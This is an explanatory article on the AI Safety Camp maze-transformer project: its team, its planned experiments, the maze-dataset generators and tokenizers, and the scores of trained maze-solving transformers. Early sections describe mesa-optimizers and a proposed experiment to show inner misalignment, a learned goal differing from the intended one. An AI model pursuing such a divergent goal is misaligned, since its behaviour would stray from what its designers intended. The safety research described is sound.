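# The AI Safety Camp maze-transformer project and the maze-dataset library

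## The AI Safety Camp project: aims, team and organization

In the maze-transformer project, a small team trained transformers, the kind of neural network used in language models, to solve mazes. The team wanted to know whether such networks search for a solution and, if so, how. The work began in March 2023 at AI Safety Camp, an online programme that forms teams around research proposals. Michael Ivanitskiy, then a second-year doctoral student in applied mathematics, led the team, and Alex Spies, a doctoral student at Imperial College London, became one of its main researchers. The group released two open-source code libraries, maze-dataset for making mazes and maze-transformer for training and analysing models on them, and later published several papers.

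The networks are transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are usually words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It is trained on next-token prediction, in which an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers over millions of examples to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To produce a longer output, the network runs repeatedly, with each new token added to the input. Nobody designs the method the network uses to make its predictions. Interpretability research tries to recover that method from the trained network. This project belongs to the mechanistic branch of the field, which looks for the specific internal parts that carry out the method.

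A maze fits this format well because the maze and its solution can be written as one sequence that lists which neighbouring cells connect, then the start and the target, then the path between them cell by cell. A transformer that continues the sequence correctly from the start of the path has solved the maze.

The team distinguished between search and heuristics as ways a model might solve a maze. They used "search" for a process that explicitly considers possible future steps before choosing the next one. A heuristic is a learned shortcut, such as a memorized answer to a recurring pattern of walls. The distinction matters for AI safety because some accounts of how AI could go wrong assume a system that has learned to search over actions in pursuit of a goal. Researchers call such a system a mesa-optimizer, a learned optimizer whose objective can differ from the one its designers trained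 it on. The two objectives may produce identical behaviour throughout training and different behaviour only under distribution shift, when the system receives data unlike its training data. Someone who could locate the search process and the goal inside a network might be able to check the goal or replace it. The project calls replacing the goal "retargeting".

### From chess to mazes

Ivanitskiy had worked on the question before the camp, as an intern at the AI safety company Conjecture under Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. The group there was trying to find search inside a fairly large transformer trained on human chess games, which proved harder than they expected. In the proposal for the 2023 camp, *Understanding Search in Transformers*, Ivanitskiy wrote that the difficulty was partly conceptual, because it was not clear what "finding search" would mean. The plan was therefore to start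 with a simpler toy task with known solutions, for which the researchers could generate as much data as they liked. Mazes are easy to generate and, in Ivanitskiy's word, "searchy".

Ivanitskiy also had an argument for using mazes. The transformer writes its path one cell at a time, so when two plausible corridors leave the starting cell, it has to choose one before writing anything about what lies beyond. If it reliably chooses the right one, he reasoned, it must in some sense have solved the entire maze by that point. A technique for extracting the rest of the path from the network's internal state at that moment would then be very useful. The importance of the first choice is especially clear in a maze without loops, where a path that takes a wrong turn can't reach the target without doubling back.

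The argument proves a little less than it seems to. To take the right first turn, a network only has to identify which branch holds the target, not the whole route. A correct turn also doesn't show how the network chose it. The crude rule "head towards the target" will get a fair number of forks right with no search at all, so the argument depends heavily on the word "reliably" and on testing with mazes where that rule fails.

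A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before each prediction. The team also pointed out that if the path has more steps than the network has layers, the network cannot just advance one step per layer. It has to handle several steps at once, for instance by treating the whole corridor between two forks as a single step.

The team also liked that nothing in the set-up prevents a model from producing a path that jumps through a wall. The model can learn the rules of the maze only from examples of legal paths, much as a language model can learn grammar, or human values, only from examples of what people want from it. Mazes therefore offered a way to study, with few resources, which changes in the data make a model break constraints that it seemed to follow in training.

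### The five planned experiments

Ivanitskiy listed five experiments and committed firmly only to the first, since early results would decide what was worth doing next.

That first experiment was the basic maze-transformer. The team would generate sequences containing a maze's connections, the target, the start and the shortest path, train a transformer on them, and measure how well it found optimal paths. They would then look at which earlier tokens the network draws on for each prediction, train simple classifiers to read facts from its internal state, and try anything else that came to mind. Ivanitskiy acknowledged that this was vague and doubted that interpretability research had a better method. The network might learn Dijkstra's algorithm, the textbook method for finding shortest paths, or it might "do something weird in a latent space".

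The second experiment concerned scaling laws, which are regular relations between a model's size and its performance. The team would train models of many sizes on mazes of many sizes to look for a scaling law for search, and see whether it held for other search-like tasks. Ivanitskiy particularly wanted to compare loss, the error that training minimizes, with accuracy at solving mazes. Loss is always available, but measuring accuracy requires a separate test. If a sudden jump in search ability left a recognizable trace in the loss, researchers could detect the jump from the loss alone.

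The third experiment addressed the safety problem most directly. Each cell of the maze, or each node of some other graph, gets a label drawn from a probability distribution *P* over ℝⁿ. The experimenters choose a target set *T* of label values, some of which *P* can produce, but never describe it to the model. Each training example consists of the labels, the connections, a starting node and the shortest path to the nearest node whose label lies in *T*, so the model has to infer *T* from the paths. Once the model reliably reaches nodes with labels in *T*, the experimenters draw labels from a different distribution *P′* and use the model's choices to reconstruct the set *T′* that it actually targets. A marked difference between *T′* and *T* would be a small, fully inspectable case of inner misalignment, in which a system's learned goal differs from the intended one.

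The fourth, retargeting by prompt, builds on this. The experimenters give the model a longer input, with several solved examples before the new problem, and generate those examples with a very different target set *T\**. The model might then aim for anything in either set, only for what the two sets share, or for something else. Ivanitskiy noted that a model that sticks to its trained target whatever the prompt contains is not always safer, though it may seem so at first, because an AI system that nobody can redirect has its own dangers.

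The last experiment adds a set *A* of states to avoid, an idea Ivanitskiy took from neuroscience. Training paths are the shortest routes to *T* that never enter *A*. The experimenters would test how robustly the model avoids *A*, try to extract what it has learned about *A* from its internals, and check whether prompts full of paths that enter *A* lead it to enter *A* too.

At best, Ivanitskiy hoped for a full mechanistic account of search in a toy domain, good enough to build a searching transformer by hand and to detect or set the states it aims for. In the proposal, he called this not particularly likely. At minimum, he promised a blog post explaining what the team had tried and why it had failed, along with the code, parts of which might be worth packaging as a library. He would also have welcomed a finding that transformers cannot search, because "that buys us a bit of time".

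### What the team expected to find

Before it had results to report, the team published its hypotheses and invited readers to challenge them. Its main prediction was that if the models learned to search, they would probably search over heuristics, working with chunks of maze larger than single cells. The team also thought it fairly plausible that the models would learn no systematic search, and that small models of this type might not be capable of it. The least interesting possibility was that the models would simply memorize every maze, which the team expected to be able to avoid by adjusting the training settings.

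The team expected some attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, to link each cell to its neighbours on the grid, whether or not there were walls between them. They thought that taking the walls into account should need at least two layers, which together would find a cell in the list of connections and then read off what it connects to. They also guessed that early layers might discard dead ends, as a different kind of network trained on pictures of mazes appeared to do. The model might also build several candidate paths in parallel and select the shortest in its last layer or two. Finally, the team reasoned that at every fork the model should have some internal trace of cells further along the path.

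The team knew that there is no sharp line between search and heuristics. A sophisticated search procedure and a crude set of shortcuts may produce the same paths on ordinary mazes, and a real search might use compressed representations that look nothing like a textbook algorithm. As one test, the team planned to give the model mazes larger or smaller than those in training, mazes with loops and so more than one route, and open fields with no walls. A model that had learned to search should do better on these than one that relied on memorized patterns. This is a reasonable first test, but a good heuristic may also transfer to new mazes, and a model that does search may fail on a large maze for an unrelated reason, such as an input longer than any in its training data.

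### The 2023 camp

The camp ran online from 4 March to 18 June 2023, and fourteen teams took part. Each team had a research lead, who had written the proposal and changed the team's direction when plans went wrong, and a team coordinator, who scheduled meetings and kept track of tasks. One person could do both jobs. Every member committed at least 10 hours a week, including a weekly meeting. Ivanitskiy, whose PhD was more or less this project, planned on 15 to 25 hours.

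When applications opened, the organizers could not promise stipends because a confirmed grant had fallen through. If they found replacement funding, participants could opt for at least $500 a month, rising to $2,000 for full-time work. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's long-term future, did pay for stipends at this edition. Its payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists a December 2022 grant of $72,500 to the organizer Remmelt Ellen for that purpose. It also lists $25,000 for Dan Valentine, a future member of the maze team, to move into technical alignment research.

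Ivanitskiy had offered to take up to four people, or more if somebody shared the organizing. The team ended up with nine members: Ivanitskiy as project lead, Spies, Valentine, Rusheb Shah, Can Rager, Lucia Quirke, Chris Mathwin, Guillaume Corlouer and Tilman Räuker.

All nine co-authored the first paper, *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023), which introduced maze-dataset. Ivanitskiy's doctoral advisers at the Colorado School of Mines, Cecilia Diniz Behn and Samy Wu Fung, were also co-authors. The group thanked AI Safety Camp and the charity AI Safety Support for backing the project and bringing many of them together, and acknowledged a grant from the US National Science Foundation. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023), the first study of the trained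 models, followed in December and listed Ivanitskiy, Spies and Räuker as its three primary contributors.

### The 2024 round and after

The project appeared again in *AI Safety Camp 2024*, the organizers' call for applications, as number 10 of 29. This round ran from January to April and asked participants for only 5 hours a week. The camp was short of funds, and its organizers had frozen their salaries and were working as volunteers.

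The new proposal, *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, put more emphasis on goals. In a maze, researchers can make the goal explicit by writing the target cell into the prompt, or leave it implied, as with the hidden target set of 2023, and then look for where the model represents it. Maze solutions are also much easier to score than chess games. The team conceded that methods built for toy models are hard to apply to large language models. It also said it believed that solving mazes *robustly* requires some kind of internal search, a stronger position than a year earlier, when it thought models might not need any.

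Ivanitskiy led the 2024 round too, this time with Räuker and Spies listed alongside. Spies can therefore fairly be described as having co-led that round, but he was a team member in 2023. His biography on the website of FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, credits him with having "led research on two AI Safety Camp projects" but does not name them. If these are the two maze rounds, the biography gives him a larger role in the first than the 2023 records do.

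By then the group had an identity apart from the camp. It publishes its code through an open-source GitHub organization called Understanding Search, and its website uses the shorter name UnSearch. Ivanitskiy made the work part of a doctoral thesis. On a personal research page, also titled *Understanding Search in Transformers*, Ivanitskiy still described the aim as finding, understanding and retargeting the search process inside transformers.

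Spies led the next major study, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards et al., 2024). Its authors included two new contributors, William Edwards and Adrians Skapars, and Spies's doctoral advisers at Imperial, Alessandra Russo and Murray Shanahan. Ivanitskiy and Räuker were the only other authors from the 2023 team. Spies had support from a British research council and a fellowship from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, held under Katsumi Inoue at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo. The National Science Foundation again supported Ivanitskiy. The Long-Term Future Fund and FAR Labs, a research workspace, helped three of the authors work together on a residency.

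In *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, a poster hosted by the Tokyo institute, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues gave three reasons for studying mazes. Small models are easier to analyse and can help researchers develop techniques for large ones. The spatial structure of a maze makes results easy to interpret by eye. Solving mazes is also a good test of whether models can plan, which has implications for AI safety. Their questions for future work were whether the structures they had found inside the models play a causal role, whether intervening on a model could make it respect constraints better, and whether they could retarget it to different goals.

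A year later, in the 2024 study, Spies and colleagues justified using mazes by their human-understandable structure, controllable complexity and relevance to spatial reasoning, and no longer listed search as a reason. The safety motive remained in another form. They hoped that knowing how a model represents its surroundings would help researchers steer AI systems and eventually constrain which features those systems acquire in training.

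## Making mazes and writing them as tokens

The team's Python library, maze-dataset, generates mazes to a user's specification, solves them, and converts them into text for a transformer or images for other kinds of network. These steps limit what anyone can conclude about the trained models. A model that has seen only one style of maze may have learned patterns specific to that style, and if the input includes the layout of the grid, the model does not have to infer it.

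Free maze generators already existed in 2023, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that they gave users little control over the algorithm and mostly produced pictures, which a text-based transformer cannot read. In *maze-dataset*, the peer-reviewed paper on the library, Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues (2025) added that they knew of no package that reliably saved a record of how it generated its mazes. Without such a record, a researcher who sees a model fail on new mazes cannot be sure how those mazes differ from the training set.

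### Configuring and generating

The user starts with a configuration, which sets the number of mazes, the grid size, the generator and its options, a random seed and any rules about where paths may start and end. The developers define the grid size by a single number in *maze_dataset.dataset.maze_dataset_config*, so a standard dataset contains only square mazes. The underlying code handles two-dimensional rectangular grids and partially supports higher dimensions. It cannot make hexagonal mazes or arbitrary networks of nodes, so running Ivanitskiy's hidden-target experiment on other graphs would need different software.

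The default generator is randomized depth-first search (RDFS). It starts at a random cell, steps to a random unvisited neighbour, and opens the wall between them. When it gets stuck, it returns to the most recent cell that still has an unvisited neighbour and continues from there until it has visited every cell. The resulting maze connects the whole grid without cycles and usually has long, winding corridors. Its long paths make RDFS a good choice for testing whether a model can solve mazes at all.

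RDFS also has three optional constraints:

- With forks switched off, the generator draws a single corridor and stops when it traps itself. Solving such a maze takes no choices, so a model that fails here has trouble reading the maze or following it.
- A cap on the number of accessible cells leaves the rest of the grid walled off. Researchers can use it to see how a model trained on full grids copes when most of the usual connections are missing.
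- A cap on depth limits how far corridors run from the starting cell, which helps to separate the effect of long paths from that of large grids.

Wilson's algorithm also makes acyclic mazes that reach every cell, but every such maze is equally likely. It begins with a maze of one cell, starts a random walk from a cell outside the maze, and continues until the walk meets the maze. It then erases any loops in the walk, adds the remaining path to the maze, and repeats the process until the maze fills the grid. RDFS produces some mazes more often than others, so a model that does well on RDFS mazes and badly on Wilson's probably relies on that bias.

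The developers later added two more generators of acyclic mazes, which they describe in maze-dataset's *maze_dataset.generation.generators*. Kruskal's algorithm goes through all possible connections in random order and opens each one that joins two regions not yet connected. Recursive division instead starts with an open grid, builds a wall across it with one gap, and repeats this on each half until no room is left. Its long straight walls look quite unlike RDFS corridors, but any two cells still have exactly one path between them. Both generators are therefore useful for testing a change of maze style under the same rules.

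Percolation opens each possible connection independently with probability *p*, so a maze can contain loops, and some cells may be unreachable from the start. With *p* = 1, it produces the open field that the team had planned to use as a test. The developers recommend values of *p* between 0.4 and 0.7 for interesting mazes.

A combined generator opens every connection that either RDFS or percolation would open. Every cell stays reachable, so a researcher can study loops without introducing isolated regions. An *n* × *n* grid has 2*n*(*n* − 1) possible connections, and RDFS opens *n*² − 1 of them. That leaves (*n* − 1)² for percolation, and each one it opens adds an independent loop. On a 10 × 10 grid, *p* = 0.1 adds about 8 loops on average, and *p* = 0.4 adds about 32.

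Prim's algorithm, which the team had planned to add in 2023, was still not working in version 1.3.2. The function of that name prints a warning and runs a variant of RDFS instead. Version 1.3.2 also never picks its random starting cell from the last row or column. This may make RDFS mazes slightly lopsided, but it does not affect Wilson's algorithm, which gives a uniform sample whichever cell it starts from.

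### Solving and filtering

The library solves each maze right after generating it. By default, it picks two different cells at random from the connected part of the maze and finds a shortest path between them with A\*. This standard algorithm first explores the cells with the lowest total of steps already taken and estimated steps remaining. The estimate is the number of steps that would remain if the maze had no walls.

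In an acyclic maze, A\* finds the only path between two cells. In a maze with loops, several paths may tie for shortest. The code in *maze_dataset.maze* has no deliberate rule for choosing between them, so the choice depends on the order in which Python goes through the candidate cells. For example, an open 10 × 10 grid has 48,620 shortest paths between opposite corners, and the dataset stores one of them.

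Training on such data teaches a model to imitate an arbitrary choice, and comparing its answers with the stored path marks correct solutions as wrong. In *maze-dit*, which describes a maze-solving model trained on other data, the developer tchauffi reported a median of about 10 million shortest routes per maze and called this kind of scoring a measure of "tie-break mimicry". A fair test checks that the model's path joins the right two cells, never crosses a wall and is as short as the stored one. The path-checking function in maze-dataset looks only for walls and the edges of the grid, so the user has to add the other checks.

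Users can also restrict the start and target to chosen cells or to dead ends. The team needed the dead-end rule to match an existing image dataset by Schwarzschild and colleagues. An acyclic maze always has at least two dead ends, but a maze with many loops may have none. When a maze has none, the library stops with an error or, if the user prefers, skips the maze and returns a smaller dataset.

The developers fitted a formula that estimates how often a percolation configuration will succeed, so that the library can attempt enough mazes to produce the number requested. A user who wants 10,000 mazes from a configuration with an estimated success rate of 25% can have the library attempt 48,001, which includes a 20% safety margin. This corrects the dataset's size, but the successful mazes will still tend to have more walls than the generator's usual output. Users should also specify that the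 start and target must differ, because the configuration notes and the path-finding code give opposite defaults.

After generation, the user can filter out mazes whose path is too short or whose start and target are too close together on the grid. A custom filter can, for example, keep only mazes where the two cells are close but the path is long, so that heading straight for the target tends to fail. Other filters remove exact or near duplicates. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found exact duplicates to be very rare even in large datasets, but this depends on the size of the grid. A 5 × 5 grid allows more than 557 million acyclic mazes that reach every cell, while a 3 × 3 grid allows only 192, so the same 3 × 3 mazes will inevitably appear in both training and test data unless the user separates them.

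### One maze as an array and as tokens

The library stores a maze as a boolean array of size 2 × rows × columns, in which 1 means open and 0 means closed. The first layer records whether each cell connects to the one below it, and the second whether it connects to the one on its right. Connections upwards and to the left are already stored in the neighbouring cells' entries. An *n* × *n* maze takes 2*n*² entries, while a full table covering every pair of cells would take *n*⁴. The program can check whether two cells connect by looking up one entry instead of searching a list.

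Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrated the format in 2025 with this 3 × 3 maze:

```
down       right        maze

1 1 1      1 0 0        (0,0)---(0,1)   (0,2)
0 0 1      0 1 0          |       |       |
0 0 0      1 1 0        (1,0)   (1,1)---(1,2)

|
                        (2,0)---(2,1)---(2,2)
```

Coordinates give the row before the column, the reverse of the usual (x, y) order, as the developers note in maze-dataset's *LatticeMaze Demo*. Each layer contains four 1s, so the maze has eight connections, which link all nine cells without forming a loop.

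Suppose the path has to run from (1,0) to (2,0). These cells are next to each other, but a wall separates them, and the only route visits eight cells: (1,0), (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,1) and (2,0). The solver has one real choice, at (1,2), where the other branch is the dead end (0,2). Even on this roundabout route, a solver following the rule "head towards the target" would turn correctly there.

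The table shows one way the library can write this maze and its path for a transformer. In the table, ↔ stands for the token that joins two connected cells, and "open" and "close" stand for the markers around each part.

| Part | Tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | open (1,2) ↔ (1,1) ; (0,0) ↔ (1,0) ; (2,1) ↔ (2,2) ; (0,2) ↔ (1,2) ; (0,1) ↔ (0,0) ; (2,0) ↔ (2,1) ; (1,1) ↔ (0,1) ; (2,2) ↔ (1,2) ; close | 34 |
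| Start | open (1,0) close | 3 |
| Target | open (2,0) close | 3 |
| Path | open (1,0) (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,2) (2,2) (2,1) (2,0) close | 10 |
| Total | | 50 |

Each connection takes four tokens: two cells, the joining token and a semicolon, which turned out to play a role in the trained models' computation as well as separating connections. The model sees the whole sequence in training, but in a test it receives only the first 41 tokens, up to the marker that opens the path, and has to produce the other nine. An *n* × *n* acyclic maze that reaches every cell takes 4*n*² + 6 tokens, plus one for each cell on the path.

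### What the format gives away

The default format gives the model as little information as possible about the grid. A human reader can see that the label "(1,0)" is a pair of coordinates, but the network receives only an arbitrary number for each cell. That number doesn't indicate that (1,0) is next to (1,1) or in the same row as (1,2). If researchers later find a map of the grid inside a trained model, the model must have learned it from its training sequences. Using one token per cell also simplifies the analysis, because the information about a cell's identity starts out in one place.

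The library shuffles the list of connections and the order of the two cells in each connection. It can therefore write the 3 × 3 maze above in 8! × 2⁸ ways, or just over ten million. Shuffling means the model has to use the cells themselves to locate a connection in the maze. If the library always listed connections from the top left to the bottom right, the model could estimate a connection's location from its position in the list.

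The numbering of the cells also has a purpose. Counting row by row would make (1,0) the fourth cell of a 3 × 3 grid and the sixth of a 5 × 5 grid. The library instead numbers the top-left 2 × 2 block first, then the rest of the 3 × 3 block, and so on:

```
1 2 5
3 4 7
6 8 9
```

Each cell then has the same number on every grid that contains it, so a model trained on 5 × 5 mazes can take a 3 × 3 maze without any conversion. A model cannot take mazes larger than those it was trained on, because its training did not include the tokens for the outer cells. The team had hoped to test models on larger mazes, which would require training them on those tokens in some other way.

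The main alternative is to write the row and column as separate tokens. This lengthens the 50-token example to 76 tokens, or 154 if brackets and commas are also tokens. A large grid needs far fewer distinct tokens this way, but the model can see from the tokens which cells share a row or column, and it has to combine several tokens to identify one cell.

The library can also draw a maze as a grid of coloured pixels, with one pixel for each cell and one for each possible wall or opening, so the 3 × 3 maze becomes a 7 × 7 image. For training, it can supply pairs of images, one showing the unsolved maze and the other only the solution. These suit networks designed for images, but they reveal still more of the maze's layout, because cells that are neighbours in the maze are already neighbours in the image. Finding a map of the grid inside such a network would therefore be much less surprising.

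### From the preprint to the current release

In 2023, Ivanitskiy and colleagues presented the library mainly as a tool for studying distribution shift, and it offered a handful of text formats. The peer-reviewed paper, published in the *Journal of Open Source Software* in October 2025, put more emphasis on testing how language models reason about space. By then the library had gained Kruskal's algorithm, recursive division, the endpoint rules and a new system for converting mazes to text. That system has 19 settings, which can be combined in over 5.8 million ways, and each combination counts as a separate tokenizer.

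The developers calculate the exact number as 5,878,656 in maze-dataset's *demo mazetokenizermodular*. It is the product of 9 ways to write a cell, 216 ways to write the connections, 1,008 ways to write the path and 3 ways to handle the target, one of which leaves it out. The options are less varied than the total suggests, since eight of the nine ways to write a cell differ only in punctuation.

Some of the settings correspond to research questions, which the developers describe in maze-dataset's *maze_dataset.tokenization*. By default, the list contains each connection once, in one direction, and a model might handle a path differently when it crosses the connection the other way. Listing both directions removes that asymmetry. Another setting reduces the path to the start, the forks and the target, which would shorten the example's path from eight cells to three and might lead a model to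 represent forks differently from corridors. The list can also show walls instead of connections, or both, and the path can consist of compass directions, turns or distances. Six more settings, which the developers have not tested, would bring the total to 86 million.

According to the maze-dataset package page, the latest release as of May 2026 was 1.4.2, and some of the text conversion features did not work on macOS. Since version 1.0, the library has used one fixed vocabulary, which supports grids of up to 50 × 50 with one token per cell and up to 128 × 128 with separate row and column tokens. Anyone reproducing the early experiments needs the older conversion code. The new vocabulary assigns different numbers to the same text, so a model trained on the old numbers would get the wrong input for every maze.

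### Saving datasets and generation times

The library saves a dataset together with its full configuration, including the source code of the generator and a list of the filters applied. The file name includes a short code computed from the configuration. When a user asks for a dataset, the library looks for a matching saved copy and generates a new one only if it finds none. The developers also list downloading as an option in *maze_dataset.dataset*, but they had not yet implemented it in version 1.4.0.

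The choice of generator hardly affects the running time for small mazes but affects it a great deal for large ones, as the 2025 timings by Ivanitskiy and colleagues show. The timings are average milliseconds per maze without parallel processing.

| Generator | Side up to 10 | Side 11 to 32 | Side over 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDFS | 2.8 | 20.3 | 131.8 |
| RDFS without forks | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| RDFS, 20 accessible cells | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
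| RDFS with percolation, *p* = 0.4 | 3.0 | 36.5 | 233.5 |
| Percolation, *p* = 1 | 2.6 | 37.2 | 242.5 |
| Kruskal | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.8 |
| Recursive division | 1.7 | 8.9 | 42.1 |
| Wilson | 7.8 | 188.6 | 3,992.6 |

In 2023 the team wrote that generation time grows exponentially with maze size for all algorithms, and in 2025 it softened this to "roughly exponentially". The timings support neither claim. RDFS takes about 7 times as long on medium grids as on small ones, and about 6.5 times as long on large grids as on medium ones. For Wilson's algorithm the factors are about 24 and 21. If growth were exponential, the second factor would be much larger than the first, because the side length increases more from medium to large grids than from small to medium. The team's 2025 graph also appears to use logarithmic scales for both size and time. A straight line on such a graph indicates that time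 grows as a fixed power of the side length, which is far slower than exponential growth.

Large mazes therefore take less time to generate than the team implies, except with Wilson's algorithm, which is about 30 times slower than RDFS on the largest grids. At these speeds, a single processor core would need about 47 minutes to make a million small mazes with RDFS and about 46 days to make a million large ones with Wilson's algorithm.

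## Training a transformer on mazes and scoring its paths

The team's second library, maze-transformer, trains models on these token sequences and tests the trained models. Its project page, understanding-search's *Maze Transformer*, lists notebooks for training a model, scoring it on a set of mazes, and plotting which cells or tokens the model attends to. The library works with TransformerLens, a separate tool that lets researchers record and change a transformer's internal activations while it runs.

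A warning on the maze-transformer page says that the code may not work with the latest versions of maze-dataset and TransformerLens, which have both changed significantly since the team last maintained it. There are no packaged releases, so anyone who wants to rerun the early experiments has to work out which older versions are compatible.

### The training task

Training uses ordinary next-token prediction. For a sequence of tokens *x*₁, *x*₂, and so on, the procedure minimizes the loss

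*L* = −Σ log *P*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ),

which falls as the model gives more probability to each token that actually comes next. In a maze sequence, much of this is guesswork. The list of connections is in random order, so no model can reliably predict which connection will follow. For one of its two main models, the team therefore counted the loss only on the path.

As the team intended, this loss allows the model to output paths that go through walls. It depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it penalizes a jump through a wall no more than a legal wrong turn. The model can also output a punctuation mark in the middle of the path.

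### Scoring rollouts and single tokens

To test a model, Ivanitskiy and colleagues had it generate a path for a new maze, always taking the most probable token, until it produced the end-of-path marker. They scored each generated path, or rollout, in three ways. A rollout is exactly correct if it matches the shortest path cell for cell. It is valid if it never crosses a wall, even if it doubles back. It reaches the target if its last cell is the target, regardless of the route.

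The 3 × 3 maze in the previous section shows how these scores can differ. A path that lists only the start (1,0) and the target (2,0) reaches the target but isn't valid, because it goes through a wall. A path that enters the dead end at (0,2), comes back and continues to the target is valid but not exactly correct. A path that stops in the dead end is still valid, though it doesn't reach the target.

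The team also tested single tokens by giving the model the correct path up to some point and checking only the next token. Several of these tests check little more than the format, such as whether the model begins the path with the start cell and closes it after the target. A test on a random cell between the two mostly measures whether the model can follow a corridor. The first step after the start is harder because the start often has several open neighbours and only one leads to the target. In a maze without forks, the first step is the only one that involves a choice.

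Cells in a 6 × 6 acyclic maze have 1.94 open neighbours on average. A model that picked an open neighbour at random would therefore get at least 51% of first steps right, which is a rough baseline for the first-step scores.

### The 2023 models: hallway and jirpy

The smaller model, hallway, has about 1.2 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The team trained it on 3 million mazes without forks. The larger model, jirpy, has about 9.6 million parameters, and the team trained it on 5 million mazes that had forks and varied in size. These parameter totals come from the paper's main text, and the appendix swaps them. A standard estimate for this kind of network, 12 × layers × width², supports the main text, giving 1.2 million for hallway (6 layers, width 128) and 9.4 million for jirpy (12 layers, width 256).

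The table gives their scores on new RDFS mazes. Each score comes from 256 mazes, so the margin of error is up to about six percentage points either way.

| Score | hallway, 6 × 6 | jirpy, 6 × 6 | hallway, 7 × 7 | jirpy, 7 × 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct | 24.2% | 82.4% | 36.7% | 29.3% |
| Valid | 37.5% | 84.0% | 41.4% | 29.7% |
| Target reached | 94.5% | 99.2% | 76.6% | 98.4% |
| First step | 67.2% | 86.7% | 65.6% | 60.2% |
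| Random step between start and target | 92.2% | 99.2% | 97.3% | 88.7% |

On 6 × 6 mazes, jirpy follows corridors almost perfectly and makes most of its mistakes when it has to choose a direction. It gets 13.3% of first steps wrong, which would account for about three quarters of its failed rollouts.

Jirpy produces far fewer valid paths when the maze has one extra row and column. On 7 × 7 mazes it still ends at the target 98.4% of the time, but only 29.7% of its paths are valid, so in more than two thirds of the mazes it reaches the target by breaking the rules. Its first steps are not far above the random baseline, and its corridor-following accuracy drops from 99.2% to 88.7% on a single step. Errors add up over a path. If each step independently had an 88.7% chance of being right, ten in a row would all be right only about 30% of the time.

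The almost identical scores for exact and valid paths suggest why jirpy goes through walls. The training paths all end at the target and never double back, although doubling back is the only legal way to recover from a wrong turn in these mazes. After a mistake, jirpy therefore has to do something its examples don't, and it usually crosses a wall to reach the target rather than ending somewhere else.

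This is limited evidence of a goal. The target cell is in the prompt and every training path ends with it, so a model can score well on reaching the target by learning to copy one token at the right moment. The result does show that a model can respect the walls in most mazes like its training data and ignore them in slightly larger ones, while the score for reaching the target hardly changes. The team had hoped mazes would expose this kind of failure.

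Resemblance to the training data seems to matter more than difficulty. Mazes without forks are simpler to solve, but jirpy got only 38.7% of the 6 × 6 ones exactly right, less than half its score on mazes with forks. Hallway, which was trained only on mazes without forks, scored just 38.3% on the same 6 × 6 mazes. The team suggested that the 6 × 6 prompts may have been unusually short for hallway.

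Ivanitskiy and colleagues also compared a range of model settings. Only width and training time seemed to correlate with better performance, and the correlations were too weak to support strong conclusions. Ivanitskiy had proposed looking for a scaling law for search, and these results fell far short of one.

### Stan, Terry and longer inputs

For the 2024 study, Spies and colleagues trained a new set of models and chose the best one for each of two kinds of positional encoding, which represents each token's place in the sequence. Stan, which uses learned encoding, solved 96.6% of mazes, and Terry, which uses rotary encoding, solved 94.3%. Both have 6 layers and about 19 million parameters, twice as many as jirpy. Their scores aren't directly comparable with jirpy's because jirpy was trained on different mazes.

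The training set contained full 5 × 5 mazes and sparse 6 × 6 mazes, placed inside a 7 × 7 lattice so that all 49 cell tokens appeared in training. This solved the problem of unseen tokens in larger mazes, but their longer connection lists remained a problem. The list for a full 7 × 7 maze is about twice as long as the list for a full 5 × 5 maze, with 48 connections instead of 24.

When Spies and colleagues tested all their models on mazes with more connections than any in training, only those with rotary encoding had any success. A model with learned encoding has a table with one row of numbers for each position, and it adds the matching row to each token. Stan's table has 512 rows and accounts for the entire difference in size between Stan and Terry. Training never adjusts the rows for positions beyond the longest training sequence, so those rows are essentially noise. Rotary encoding has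 no table and instead takes the numbers that attention compares and rotates them by an angle that grows with position, so the comparison depends on how far apart two tokens are. Looking three tokens back therefore works in much the same way at position 180 as at position 40.

Running out of usable positions may also explain jirpy's collapse on 7 × 7 mazes, since its architecture follows GPT, which uses learned positional encoding.

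### Other ways of training a maze solver

The mazes soon found users outside the team. In the 2025 library paper, Ivanitskiy and colleagues listed nine papers by other groups.

In one of these studies, *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024), Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues at Meta asked whether next-token prediction is a good way to teach planning. They compared it with a method that hides a random share of the tokens and trains the model to fill them in from the rest, so the model has to predict cells several steps ahead and sometimes backwards from later ones. In testing, both kinds of model wrote the path one cell at a time from the start. All the models had about 8 million parameters and were trained on 100,000 RDFS mazes. The scores are percentages of exactly correct paths on new mazes.

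| Training method | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 15 × 15 | 20 × 20 | 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 20.6 | 18.8 |
| Multi-step | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 |

Nolte and colleagues link the weakness of next-token training to a shortcut that earlier researchers had identified. During training, the model is always given the correct path so far, so it can predict most cells by continuing along the corridor, and looking ahead helps only at forks. This fits jirpy's scores, which were weakest on the first step.

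The comparison leaves open whether next-token prediction can produce a good solver. On 10 × 10 mazes, the next-token model learned its training examples well but never got much beyond 45% on new ones, a sign of overfitting. It trained on the same 100,000 mazes up to 3,000 times, whereas jirpy had 5 million mazes for a much smaller grid. The gap might narrow with more varied data. The two kinds of model also differed in architecture, though Nolte and colleagues gave the next-token model the design that suited it better.

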